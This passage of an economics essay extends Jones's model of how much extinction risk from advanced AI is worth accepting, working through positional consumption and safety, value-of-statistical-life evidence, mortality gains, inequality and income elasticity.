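With h = 0 this is the rule for a private ratio, and with h = 1 the factor in brackets is 1, so α has no effect. The illustration in Frank and Sunstein has h = 1/2. The table gives the years of use and the chance of extinction for an observed ratio of 6 under logarithmic utility.

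| Who pays along with the worker | α = 0.2 | α = 1/3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (h = 0) | 25 years, 22% | 10 years, 9.5% | Never |
| Half of the reference group (h = 1/2) | 32.5 years, 28% | 25 years, 22% | 20 years, 18% |
| The whole reference group (h = 1) | 40 years, 33% | 40 years, 33% | 40 years, 33% |

With h = 1/2 and α = 1/3, the factor in brackets is 0.8, the same as for someone who pays alone and has an α of 0.2. Society should therefore use the AI for 25 years and accept a 22 percent risk. The α above which society should never use the AI rises from 0.4 to 0.57. That is still below the 0.6 that Frank and Sunstein derived from the pay of research chemists, so under their estimate society should not use the AI even in the middle case.

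In the table, the extinction risk worth taking varies about as much with h, which is unknown, as with α. If good evidence showed that workers compare themselves mainly with coworkers, most of the original 33 percent would remain even if α turned out to be large.

Kniesner and Viscusi's wage-rank estimates point in the opposite direction. The smaller of their two reductions in the VSL, 25 percent, would lower the ratio from 6 to 4.5.

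If the equation shows what people would pay with their relative position held constant, 4.5 is already the social ratio. The ratio then has to rise by 5.5 to reach 10, so society should use the AI for 55 years and accept a 42 percent chance of extinction, as in a model with α = 0. On this reading, relative consumption makes extinction risk more acceptable.

The other possibility is that wage rank only improves the estimate of what an individual pays for safety. In that case 4.5 is a private ratio, and α still applies. With α = 1/3, the social ratio is 6.75, which gives 32.5 years of use and a 28 percent risk. If the fall in the VSL were 33 percent, the private ratio would be 4 and the social ratio 6. The two corrections would then cancel, giving Jones's 33 percent risk again.

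Neither reading deserves much weight, given the weaknesses of the wage-rank estimates. But the calculation shows that the accepted risk depends heavily on v. Using Jones's later figure for American consumption, which has nothing to do with status, raises the accepted risk by about as much as the first reading does.

### How economists usually measure the value of a life

The most common kind of evidence about the VSL therefore matters for the stopping rule. The OECD review *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) distinguishes surveys from studies of real choices, such as accepting dangerous work for higher pay or buying a helmet.

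More studies now use surveys than real choices. With extreme estimates removed, the OECD database includes 170 survey studies and 106 studies of real choices. But the studies of real choices report more estimates, 2,089 compared with 1,874 from surveys. About nine in ten of them use wages, and the rest use consumer purchases.

The United States has historically estimated the VSL mainly from real choices and Europe mainly from surveys, though American agencies now use both. The VSL of $10 million behind Jones's ratio of 6 is in line with American government figures, so wages are probably the most important evidence for it. Workers choose their jobs individually, in firms where colleagues make the same trade between pay and risk. This fits the first two rows of the table better than the third, so Jones's 33 percent is probably too high for people who care about their relative consumption.

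It would be harder to tell whether a ratio from European surveys is private or social. According to the OECD, one common type of survey asks people about either a private product that reduces their own risk or a public program that reduces everybody's. An answer can give a social ratio only if it is about a public program and the respondent assumes that their neighbors will pay too. Anyone using a survey-based VSL in a model of extinction risk would have to check the questionnaire for what respondents were told about who pays.

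The averages from surveys and from studies of real choices don't settle the matter. If surveys mostly measured shared payments and wages mostly measured private ones, surveys should produce higher values among people who care about relative consumption. Across all years, surveys average $7.1 million and studies of real choices average $8.4 million, the opposite of that pattern. Among studies published since 2009, surveys average more, at $7.3 million compared with $6.5 million. But surveys cover more of the world's poorer countries, where people can afford to pay less for safety, and many surveys ask about private products.

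## Is safety itself valued by comparison with others?

Dividing the private life-year ratio by 1 − α is correct only if people don't compare their safety with others'. If they do, someone who pays for extra safety when others don't also buys the satisfaction of being safer than them, which nobody gets when everyone's safety improves equally. The positionality of safety, β, is the share of the benefit of extra safety that comes from this comparison. Suppose a worker with a β of 0.2 gives up $1,000 a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Then $800 pays for the lower risk and $200 for being safer than other people.

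Frank and Sunstein assume that people value safety, health care and leisure mostly for their own sake, which puts β well below α.

### How β changes the life-year ratio

Let V be the value of a year of life to someone whose own survival becomes more likely while other people's does not. The private life-year ratio is then V/(U_c · c). When everyone pays for safety and everyone gets it, nobody becomes safer than anybody else, so the year is worth only (1 − β)V. Nobody falls behind in consumption either, so each dollar costs only (1 − α)U_c. Therefore

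social ratio = private ratio × (1 − β)/(1 − α).

Extinction threatens everyone equally, so this ratio applies to it. The table starts from a private ratio of 6 and α = 0.4, and uses Jones's simpler model with logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard.

| β | Social ratio today | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.5% |
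| 0.2 | 8 | 20 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 60 | 45% |

When β equals α, comparison lowers the value of survival and the value of growth by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 6 and Jones's original answer of 40 years doesn't change. When β is 0.6, comparison lowers the value of survival by a larger proportion, and people who care about relative position should accept more risk of extinction than people who don't. Even a β of 0.1 changes the answer from never using the AI to using it for ten years.

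The condition β = α doesn't depend on how many other people pay. If half of a worker's reference group makes the same trade, the worker gains less relative safety but also loses less relative income. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, that worker's payment reflects 90 percent of V and 80 percent of U_c. If the observed ratio is 6, we find the social ratio, where everyone pays, by multiplying 6 by (0.8/0.9) ÷ (0.6/0.8). The result is 7.1, compared with 8 if nobody else in the group had made the trade. If α and β were equal, the social ratio would still be 6.

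Kniesner and Viscusi found that the VSL fell by 25 percent when they controlled for wage rank. Taken at face value, that fall would require a β of 0.55 if α is 0.4. More than half of what workers pay for safety would have to be for being safer than others.

Whether people value safety by comparison with others is a separate question from how much of life's value comes from status. Someone who lives mainly for the admiration of others loses all of it by dying, however safe everyone else is. Such a person could have a β of 0, because they pay for safety only to get more years of admiration. Their β is above 0 only if they also value being safer than other people.

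### The two workers again

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares the competition for relative position with an arms race. Two rival countries overspend on weapons because falling behind a rival in weapons is worse than falling behind in consumer goods. If they cared equally about their relative position in both, there would be no arms race, because the discomfort of having fewer consumer goods than the rival would exactly offset the appeal of having more weapons.

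The same thing happens to Smith and his neighbor, who can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 and earning more than the other at $100. Suppose that being safer than the other is also worth $100, and being less safe is as bad as losing $100. If Smith takes the safe job while his neighbor takes the risky one, he loses $100 by earning less and gains $100 by being safer. The safe job is then worth $400 to him and the risky job $350, whatever his neighbor does. Both men take the safe job, and they would switch only if the risky job paid $100 more than the safe one, which is what safety itself is worth to them.

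If being safer than the other man were worth $200, both men would buy too much safety. Suppose the risky job pays $450. If both took it, each would be better off, with $450 instead of $400. But if Smith takes it alone, he gains $100 by earning more than the other man and loses $200 by being less safe, which leaves him with $350. So both stay in the safe job, and an economist who judged by their choices would overestimate the value of safety.

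### Which goods do people compare?

Frank uses two hypothetical choices to compare housing with vacation time. In the first, a person can have a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 square feet, or a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. In the second, a person can have four weeks of vacation while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most people say they would take the four weeks. Frank concludes that relative position matters more for housing than for vacation.

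These answers don't establish the conclusion, though it may be right. If people compare by difference, anyone whose positionality for housing is above 0.25 would take the smaller house, and anyone whose positionality for vacation is below 0.4 would take the longer vacation. Someone with a positionality of 0.3 for both would therefore give the majority answer to both questions. A percentage from such a question measures how many people lie above a threshold that depends on the numbers in the question.

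Sara Solnick and David Hemenway introduced these two-world questions in a 1998 survey. According to Alpizar and colleagues, about half of the respondents preferred the higher relative income, but only 20 percent of the American students chose one week of vacation when others had none rather than two weeks when others had four. Solnick and Hemenway later extended the questions to more goods. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005) reported that health and safety were among the least positional, according to a quotation in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa*.

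They also found more positional answers about public goods than about private ones. That doesn't imply a high β for extinction, even though preventing extinction is a public good. People can compare their neighborhood's playgrounds with another's, but no neighborhood can be better protected than another against everyone dying.

Alpizar and colleagues used repeated choices to estimate the degree of positionality itself. In the second part of their experiment, 325 Costa Rican students imagined a grandchild whose employer provided a car, housing, insurance or vacation, and chose between societies where other people received more or less of it. The median degree of positionality was between 0.5 and 0.75 for cars and housing and below 0.25 for insurance and vacation. The researchers were surprised that the means for insurance and vacation were still fairly high. About half of the students chose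 the positional option for vacation, compared with 20 percent of American students asked a similar question.

Some of this may come from students who always chose the absolute option or always chose the relative one. The differences between goods became larger when the researchers excluded these students.

Insurance also protects people's money more than their lives. Car safety is closer to the kind of good that economists use to value life. In *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (2007), Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, in contrast to leisure and car safety. An earlier version of the study (Martinsson, Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson, 2003) suggested that both leisure and car safety might not be positional at all, but the published summary limited that suggestion to leisure. These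 results are the best available reason to think that β is below α, though β may not be 0.

### Health, lifespans and waiting lists

In *Do people desire to be healthier than other people?*, Wouters, van Exel and colleagues (2013) asked 143 people in the Netherlands two-world questions. Between 22 and 47 percent chose the positional option for income, vacation, intelligence and other goods outside health, compared with 11 to 31 percent for health and health care.

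Their questions included lifespan, which is closer to the value of survival than cars or vacations are. At most 22 percent of respondents would give up years of their own life to outlive others, compared with 30 percent who chose the higher relative income. But 31 percent would make the same trade with their child's lifespan. The contrast between lifespan and income is therefore smaller than the general finding about health suggests, and for children it disappears. The researchers recruited people through social networks and on a university campus, so these percentages may not hold for the Dutch population.

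Celse and Grolleau (2021), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, found that most people in their survey wanted everyone to receive the same amount of a health benefit, but positional answers were significantly more common when the benefit concerned physical appearance. Looking healthier than others may bring rewards that a lower risk of a hidden disease does not.

Answers to two-world questions can be misleading because they may reflect a wish for equality rather than a wish to be ahead. In Frank's housing example, the option with the smaller house also has the smaller gap between neighbors, so an egalitarian might choose it. *Self-interest, positional concerns and distributional considerations in healthcare preferences* (Daniel, van Exel and Chorus, 2023), the most recent of these studies, describes an experiment designed to separate the two motives.

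In October 2021, researchers asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a disease whose patients must wait 3 to 15 weeks for treatment. Of the participants, 1,552 chose for themselves and 1,540 chose for a relative or friend. Each made 15 choices between two plans that showed how long different shares of patients would wait and where the person they were choosing for would be in the queue. The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to a shorter wait of their own, a better place relative to others, and a shorter average wait for all patients.

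| People choosing for themselves | Own wait | Relative position | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Britain | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Relative position had the smallest weight in both countries, but it was statistically significant, and in the United States it almost equaled the weight on a person's own wait. Dividing the weight on position by the sum of the first two columns gives 0.5 for the Americans and 0.31 for the British, both well inside the range of estimates for α.

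These weights are not estimates of β, however. The researchers recorded which plan was better on each count but not by how many weeks, so the weights don't measure the value of one more week. The weight on position also depends heavily on what else is in the model. When the researchers left out the average wait, the weight on position fell almost to zero for the Americans and became negative for the British. A waiting list also draws more attention to other people than a small risk of death usually does. Patients can see who goes ahead of them, but few workers know whether their risk of dying this year is higher than their neighbor's.

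None of these studies asked people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death while varying the risk that others face. Asking this would measure β directly. A survey could describe a device that removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, then ask respondents what they would pay if only they could have it and what they would pay if other people received it free. Nobody else pays in either case, so a lower amount in the second would point to β rather than α. Some respondents might also pay less because their families would already be safer, so the survey would have to rule that out.

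Until someone runs such a survey, a β below α seems more likely than not, because most of the evidence on safety and health fits it and safety is harder for others to see than consumption. But the case for setting β at exactly 0 is weak. With α = 0.4, the acceptable extinction risk in the earlier table is 9.5 percent if β is 0.1 and 18 percent if β is 0.2, both still well below Jones's 33 percent.

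### What if AI makes people live longer?

Advanced AI may also bring medical progress. Jones includes this in his second model, where adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If AI raises growth to 10 percent and also halves mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the risk cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with a curvature (γ) of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with γ = 3.

Halving mortality is a large change, since it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. It matters so much because Jones discounts each year's utility by 1 percent plus the mortality rate, so the total discount falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. A constant utility of 1 a year is then worth 1/0.015, or 66.7, instead of 1/0.02, or 50. These totals can be read as discounted years of life.

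For γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent and the discounted total is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

With AI, growth of 10 percent and lower mortality give

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the total would be 438 and the cutoff would be 26 percent. Therefore, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from the longer lives.

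Now suppose that consumption is purely relative, so that α = 1 and a rise in everyone's consumption is worth nothing. Each year of life has the same utility, U, however rich everyone becomes. Faster growth alone would justify no risk at all. But if AI halves mortality, the discounted total still rises from U/0.02 to U/0.015, and the cutoff is

1 − (U/0.015)⁻¹ × (U/0.02) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25 percent.

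U cancels, so neither the life-year ratio nor the curvature of utility matters. The next table covers the cases in between. It uses the social ratio that follows from a private ratio of 6 when β is 0, and a curvature of γ = 2 for changes in everyone's consumption.

| α | Social ratio today | Cutoff for growth of 10% alone | Cutoff for growth of 10% and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
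| 0.2 | 7.5 | 4.0% | 28.3% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 3.1% | 27.6% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.1% | 26.7% |
| 1 | no limit | 0% | 25.0% |

As α rises from 0 to 0.6, the cutoff for growth alone falls by more than half, while the cutoff for growth combined with longer lives falls by less than a tenth. Someone who cares a lot about relative consumption therefore has almost as much reason as anyone else to risk extinction for a longer life.

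### How solid is the 25 percent?

The cutoff depends on how much AI would reduce mortality. If AI cut mortality by a tenth instead of a half, from 1 to 0.9 percent, the cutoff with purely relative consumption would be 1 − 1.9/2, or 5 percent. This is about the same as the cutoff for growth of 10 percent among people who make no comparisons.

The calculation also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones notes that delaying the use of AI until the risk is lower may be optimal. Suppose that waiting ten years would make the AI completely safe, and that it would then halve mortality as it would today. With purely relative consumption, waiting gives 63.6 discounted years of life, compared with 66.7 for a successful adoption now. The highest risk worth taking to avoid the delay is then 4.5 percent. The larger figure applies only if refusing the risk means giving up the medical gains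 permanently.

A lower discount rate has the opposite effect. Jones considers a case where the discount rate, including mortality, is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. If AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, the cutoff for γ = 2 is 91.2 percent. With purely relative consumption it would be 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 90.9 percent, so comparisons make almost no difference. The cutoff is this high because the discounted total rises from 182 to 2,000 years, most of them in the distant future. This assumes that mortality stays lower for all that time. Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently, though he gives another example to show that the result doesn't depend on this.

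A positive β would not by itself lower the 25 percent cutoff. If comparison reduces the value of every shared improvement in survival by the same proportion, it shrinks both the loss from extinction and the gain from lower mortality by that proportion. The cutoff falls if people judge the length of their lives against what is normal. Extra decades would then be worth less to each person because everyone else gets them too, while extinction would still take away their whole normal lifespan.

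Suppose 40 percent of the value of the extra years comes from outliving other people. Adoption adds 16.7 discounted years, but they would be worth only 10 years when everyone gets them. With purely relative consumption, the cutoff would fall from 25 percent to 1 − 50/60, or 17 percent. If the extra years had no value except for outliving others, the cutoff would be 0.

In the Dutch survey, Wouters and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose the positional option when it gave them a life of 80 years than when it gave them 70. They suggest that people may want a certain minimum before they start to care about their relative position. If so, lifespans could become more positional as they approach 200 years, though the survey is only a small hint of this. But outliving everyone else means losing one's friends and family, and some people would value an extra century more if others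 had it too.

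## Do very large or unequal gains change the answer?

The degree of positionality, α, describes what one more dollar is worth. That is enough to decide whether to use a powerful AI for another year. But AI might multiply everyone's consumption many times over, and to value a gain that large, we need to know what all the extra dollars are worth together.

The simplest case is a one-time gamble. Society can stay at today's consumption forever, or adopt an AI that either kills everyone at once or immediately raises consumption to a new permanent level. If a year of life has utility U₀ today and U₁ after the gain, the risk cutoff is 1 − U₀/U₁. Today's consumption is again set to 1, the private life-year ratio is 6, and people don't compare their safety with anyone else's.

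### A tenfold gain for everyone

Under logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption adds (1 − α) × log 10, or 2.3 × (1 − α), to a utility that starts at 6.

| α | Utility after the gain | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 28% |
| 1/3 | 7.54 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 6.92 | 13% |

A society with α = 0.6 would therefore accept a 13 percent risk of extinction to become ten times richer, though under the stopping rule the same society would never use the AI. The two answers are consistent because, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, consumption takes 23 years to rise tenfold, and the risk over those years adds up to 21 percent. That is more than the 13 percent this society would accept, and very slightly more than a society with α = 1/3 would accept.

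### Unlimited consumption

When the curvature of utility (γ) is 2, utility has an upper limit, and the answer depends on how comparison enters the formula. In the version that uses c/C^α, utility is 7 − C^α/c. If everyone consumes the same amount c, this becomes

U = 7 − 1/c^(1−α).

As c grows without limit, the last term disappears and utility approaches 7. The cutoff for unlimited consumption is therefore 1 − 6/7, or 1/7, for every α below 1. (Jones's own cutoff is half as large because his economy keeps growing without AI.)

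In this formula, comparisons make people approach the limit more slowly but don't lower the limit. For people to get half of the possible gain, everyone's consumption has to double if α is 0, rise 2.8-fold if α is 1/3 and rise about 1,000-fold if α is 0.9. The gain vanishes only at α = 1.

The other version adds status utility separately, as in the earlier formula U = (1 − α)w(c) + α · s(c/C). With γ = 2, w is b − 1/c, where b is the constant for the value of being alive. Status utility stays at zero as long as everyone is equal. Unlimited consumption raises w by 1, but w has a weight of only 1 − α, so utility rises from 6 to 7 − α. The cutoff is

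(1 − α)/(7 − α).

| α | Tenfold gain, c/C^α | Tenfold gain, separate status | Unlimited gain, c/C^α | Unlimited gain, separate status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 1/3 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 6% | 14% | 6% |

The two versions agree for a small gain because both start with the same private ratio and the same α. Under logarithmic utility they are the same formula, so the question has not come up until now.

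The two versions give different results because the comparative share of a dollar's value stays constant in only one of them. In the c/C^α version, that share is α however rich people become. With separate status utility, a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption cuts the value of a dollar's worth of goods for their own sake to a hundredth, but cuts the value of the status a dollar buys only to a tenth, so the comparative share rises. If it is one-third today, it will be 50 percent when everyone is twice as rich, 80 percent when they are eight times as rich and 98 percent when they are 100 times as rich.

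### Keynes's two kinds of need

The separate-status formula captures a distinction Keynes (1930) drew in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* between absolute needs, which we feel whatever the situation of other people, and relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them makes us superior to others. He expected the absolute needs to be met fairly soon, but thought the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living. He imagined people a hundred years later who were eight times better off than in 1930.

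People with needs of this kind could keep wanting more money long after raising everyone's income had stopped doing them much good. In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) consider an extreme case, a machine that makes any product for free. Luxury sneakers would no longer impress anyone, because everyone could have them. Alfano and Maffettone expect people to turn to things that take other people's time, such as handmade goods, because time would still be scarce. People might then work and spend as eagerly as they do now, so strong demand would be poor evidence that growth was making them better off.

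Keynes was more hopeful. He thought most people would come to see the love of money as a sickness and might share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. If they also stopped comparing their consumption, a raise for one person would lose most of its value. But the separate-status formula would still give the same cutoff, because status adds nothing to utility among equals.

### A formula in which comparisons justify more risk

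The difference formula, in which utility depends on c − αC, can give the opposite result, because utility has lower curvature for shared changes in consumption than for personal ones. If γ is 2 for personal changes and α is 1/3, the curvature for shared changes is 1.33, and the cutoff for unlimited consumption is 25 percent, compared with 14 percent for people who make no comparisons. If α is instead 0.5, utility is logarithmic for shared changes, so unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

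For small gains, the lower curvature doesn't make up for the loss of the comparative share. For a tenfold gain with α = 1/3, it barely does, and the cutoff rises from 13 to 15 percent.

At α = 1/3, the cutoff for unlimited consumption is 10, 14 or 25 percent depending on the formula, but all three formulas give the same answer about whether to start using the AI. We can't determine which formula is right from surveys that measure α at today's incomes.

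### When only half of the population gains

AI could also make some people much richer without changing what others consume. Suppose that half the population becomes ten times richer and the other half's consumption stays the same. Average consumption rises from 1 to 5.5. With logarithmic utility and α = 1/3, everyone loses 1/3 × log 5.5, or 0.57, in utility because the average they compare themselves with has gone up. The people who became richer also gain 2.30 from their own consumption, so their utility rises from 6 to 7.73. Utility for everyone else falls from 6 to 5.43.

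| | Cutoff with α = 0 | Cutoff with α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who become ten times richer | 28% | 22% |
| People left behind | 0% | None: they lose even if everyone survives |
| Average of both halves | 16% | 9% |
| Everyone becomes 5.5 times richer instead | 22% | 16% |

The average is the risk someone would accept if they had an even chance of ending up in either half. Inequality lowers it even if nobody makes comparisons, because money is worth less to people who already have a lot. Comparisons lower it further, to 9 percent.

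The people who become richer would accept a risk of 22 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent they would accept if everyone became ten times richer, because they also pull ahead of the other half. If they decide whether to build the AI, they will want to take a risk far too high for the population as a whole.

Modest transfers would remove some of this conflict. Each person left behind would need 77 percent more consumption to be as well off as before, which would take less than a tenth of what each of the others gains. But this only makes up for falling behind, and to also accept a 9 percent chance of dying, they would need to consume 3.2 times as much as they do today.

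These results assume that people compare themselves with the average of the whole population. If each half compared itself only with its own members, those left behind would stay at 6 and the average cutoff would be 11 percent. The same is true if only rank matters and the half that gains was already richer, because nobody's rank would change. Hopkins points out that in models based on rank, changes at the top don't affect people further down. In his own model, where the size of the gap matters, higher incomes for the rich can make the middle classes worse off even when middle-class incomes stay the same. The middle classes may also spend more on visible goods to keep up, leaving less for everything else.

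The conflict is sharper if the gains go to a single country, since extinction would still threaten everyone. Suppose everyone in the world starts with the same consumption, and a country with a twentieth of the world's population becomes ten times richer. If people compare themselves only with their compatriots and α is 1/3, the country's residents would accept a risk of up to 20 percent, but the average cutoff for the world is 1.3 percent. If people compare themselves with the whole world, average utility falls slightly even when the AI is perfectly safe.

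### How the value of a life should rise with income

One way to choose between the formulas is to look at how the VSL changes as people get richer. Economists measure this with the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent.

Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, showed that the income elasticity of the VSL is roughly the sum of two parts. As consumption rises, the first part reflects the higher utility of being alive, and the second, equal to γ, reflects the lower value of an extra dollar. If the life-year ratio is 6, the first part is 1/6, because 1 percent more consumption raises the utility of being alive by a sixth of a percent. With γ = 2 and no comparisons, the VSL should therefore rise by about 2.17 percent for each 1 percent rise in income.

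When people compare their consumption with others', it matters whether one person gets richer or everyone does. If everyone does, nobody gains status, so the utility of being alive rises by less. And when γ is 2, higher consumption by others makes an extra dollar more valuable to someone trying to keep up with them, so the utility people give up by paying for safety falls more slowly. The table shows the elasticities from each formula for γ = 2 and, where people make comparisons, α = 1/3. The last row uses the logarithmic form of status utility.

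| | One person gets richer | Everyone gets richer, from today's level | Everyone gets richer, from ten times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.01 |
| c/C^α | 2.17 | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| Separate status utility | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.18 |

The two kinds of comparison differ most clearly in the last column. If status is separate, people in a very rich society still care about each dollar because it affects their standing, so the VSL eventually grows only about as fast as income. If the c/C^α formula is right, the VSL keeps growing much faster than income. The best test would follow the VSL in one country over a long period as everyone there gets richer.

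### What studies of income and the VSL have found

Most estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL come from comparing different groups of people, and they tend to be low. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) analyzed 953 estimates of the VSL from 68 studies of wages. It found an income elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 in other countries. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in income, since the elasticity was higher among poorer populations. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys instead of wages and found an average elasticity between 0.94 and 1.05, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other differences between the studies.

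Estimates that follow one population over time are rarer and higher. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) found only two earlier ones. Costa and Kahn's figures for American workers between 1940 and 1980 imply an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0, and surveys in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 imply one of 3.0.

Hammitt and colleagues added a third case, Taiwan from 1982 to 1997. The VSL rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60 percent, which suggests an elasticity between two and five. But jobs also became much safer, and a worker's measured VSL depends on which job they choose. When the researchers estimated each worker's VSL and related it to household income and other characteristics, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They suggest that this method may reflect differences between individuals better than differences between groups. If so, the lower figure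 is less informative about what happens when everyone gets richer together.

According to the table's formulas, the VSL should rise at least as fast when one person gets richer as when everyone does, but most estimates over time are higher than those from comparing people. Caring about relative consumption could still be part of the explanation if extra status matters more to people the further ahead they are. Rich people would then value an extra dollar more than the formulas assume, and would pay a smaller share of their income for safety. With α = 1/3 and logarithmic utility from consumption itself, such status utility could produce an income elasticity of 0.6 between people and 1.1 over time. Improvements in medicine or working conditions could also have raised the VSL over time, independently of income.

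### Kaplow's puzzle

Kaplow pointed out a broader problem with the low estimates. Studies of financial markets usually find a curvature of 2 or more, and some find values above 10. The VSL should then rise by at least 2% for each 1% rise in income, but the standard estimates at the time were only 0.5% to 0.6%. Either people treat financial risks and risks of death inconsistently, or at least one set of estimates is badly wrong.

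He considered several explanations and found none sufficient. Workers may underestimate the dangers of their jobs, but richer workers are probably better informed, which should make the elasticity look too high rather than too low. Life insurance offsets part of a family's loss from a death, but a typical policy pays a few hundred thousand dollars, far less than a VSL of several million. A wish to leave money to heirs helps explain the low elasticity only if curvature is well below 1. Hammitt and colleagues cite another possible explanation from Evans and Smith, that the elasticity can be lower than the curvature if people can change how many hours they work.

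Kaplow also argued that the elasticity should be at least about 1 even if curvature is low. That depends on his utility functions, which don't include a separate constant for the value of being alive. If b is set so that the life-year ratio is 6, a curvature of 0.43 gives an elasticity of 0.6. But someone who resolved the puzzle this way would have to reject most of the financial evidence and accept much larger gambles. Without comparisons, the cutoff for a tenfold gain would be 44 percent, instead of 28 percent under logarithmic utility.

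### From the elasticity to the acceptable risk

If we knew how the VSL would change as everyone got richer, we could calculate the cutoff for a large gain without choosing a utility function. When everyone's consumption rises by 1 percent, the utility of being alive rises by (1 − α)/v percent, where v is the private life-year ratio at that level of consumption. The ratio starts at 6, and the elasticity determines how it changes as consumption rises. Adding up these small gains gives the total. The table assumes that both α and the elasticity stay constant.

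| Elasticity when everyone gets richer | Tenfold gain, α = 0 | Tenfold gain, α = 1/3 | Unlimited gain, α = 0 | Unlimited gain, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% | Any risk | Any risk |
| 1.5 | 20% | 14% | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

An α of 1/3 lowers most of these cutoffs by about 30 percent. The elasticity matters more. If it is 3, as in Chengdu, even unlimited consumption isn't worth a 10 percent risk.

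If the elasticity is exactly 1, the VSL grows in proportion to consumption and the life-year ratio stays at 6 forever. In Jones's simpler model, society stops using the AI once the ratio has risen far enough. If the ratio never rises, a society with good reason to start using the AI never has a reason to stop, and extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

This is close to what standard guidance implies. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends that governments assume an elasticity of 1, between countries and over time. It suggests checking the results with 0.5 for high-income countries and 1.5 for poorer ones, and it warns that extrapolation is especially uncertain at very high incomes. The guidance is meant for ordinary growth of about 2 percent a year. A small error in the elasticity matters little over a few decades of such growth, but it could completely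 change the answer for an AI that makes everyone 100 times richer.

Knowing the elasticity also isn't enough unless we know how α changes as everyone gets richer. With separate status utility, α rises toward 1, so further growth adds almost nothing and the cutoff is only 10 percent. The elasticity falls toward 1 at the same time, which on its own would suggest that unlimited consumption is worth any risk. To find out whether α rises, researchers would have to measure it repeatedly as incomes grow, or compare it between rich and poor societies.

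*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the VSL to measure how much better life has already become. It uses interest rates to estimate how fast the value of a dollar has fallen, and attributes the rest of the VSL's growth to higher lifetime utility. In principle, this should work even for people who care about relative consumption, because they pay for safety and save money individually, so they value a dollar the same way in both cases.

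By this measure, lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling under the usual consumption-based formulas. But the result is sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate were 4 percentage points higher than the one assumed, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half.

A fivefold rise would be hard to reconcile with the ceiling of 7 in the examples with γ = 2. Trammell and Jones suggest that utility has an upper limit only for a fixed set of goods, and that new and better goods keep raising that limit. Their example is Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. No amount of the goods then on sale could have replaced an antibiotic. If AI leads to inventions as important as antibiotics, the cutoffs for γ = 2 are too low, whether or not people compare their consumption with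 others'.
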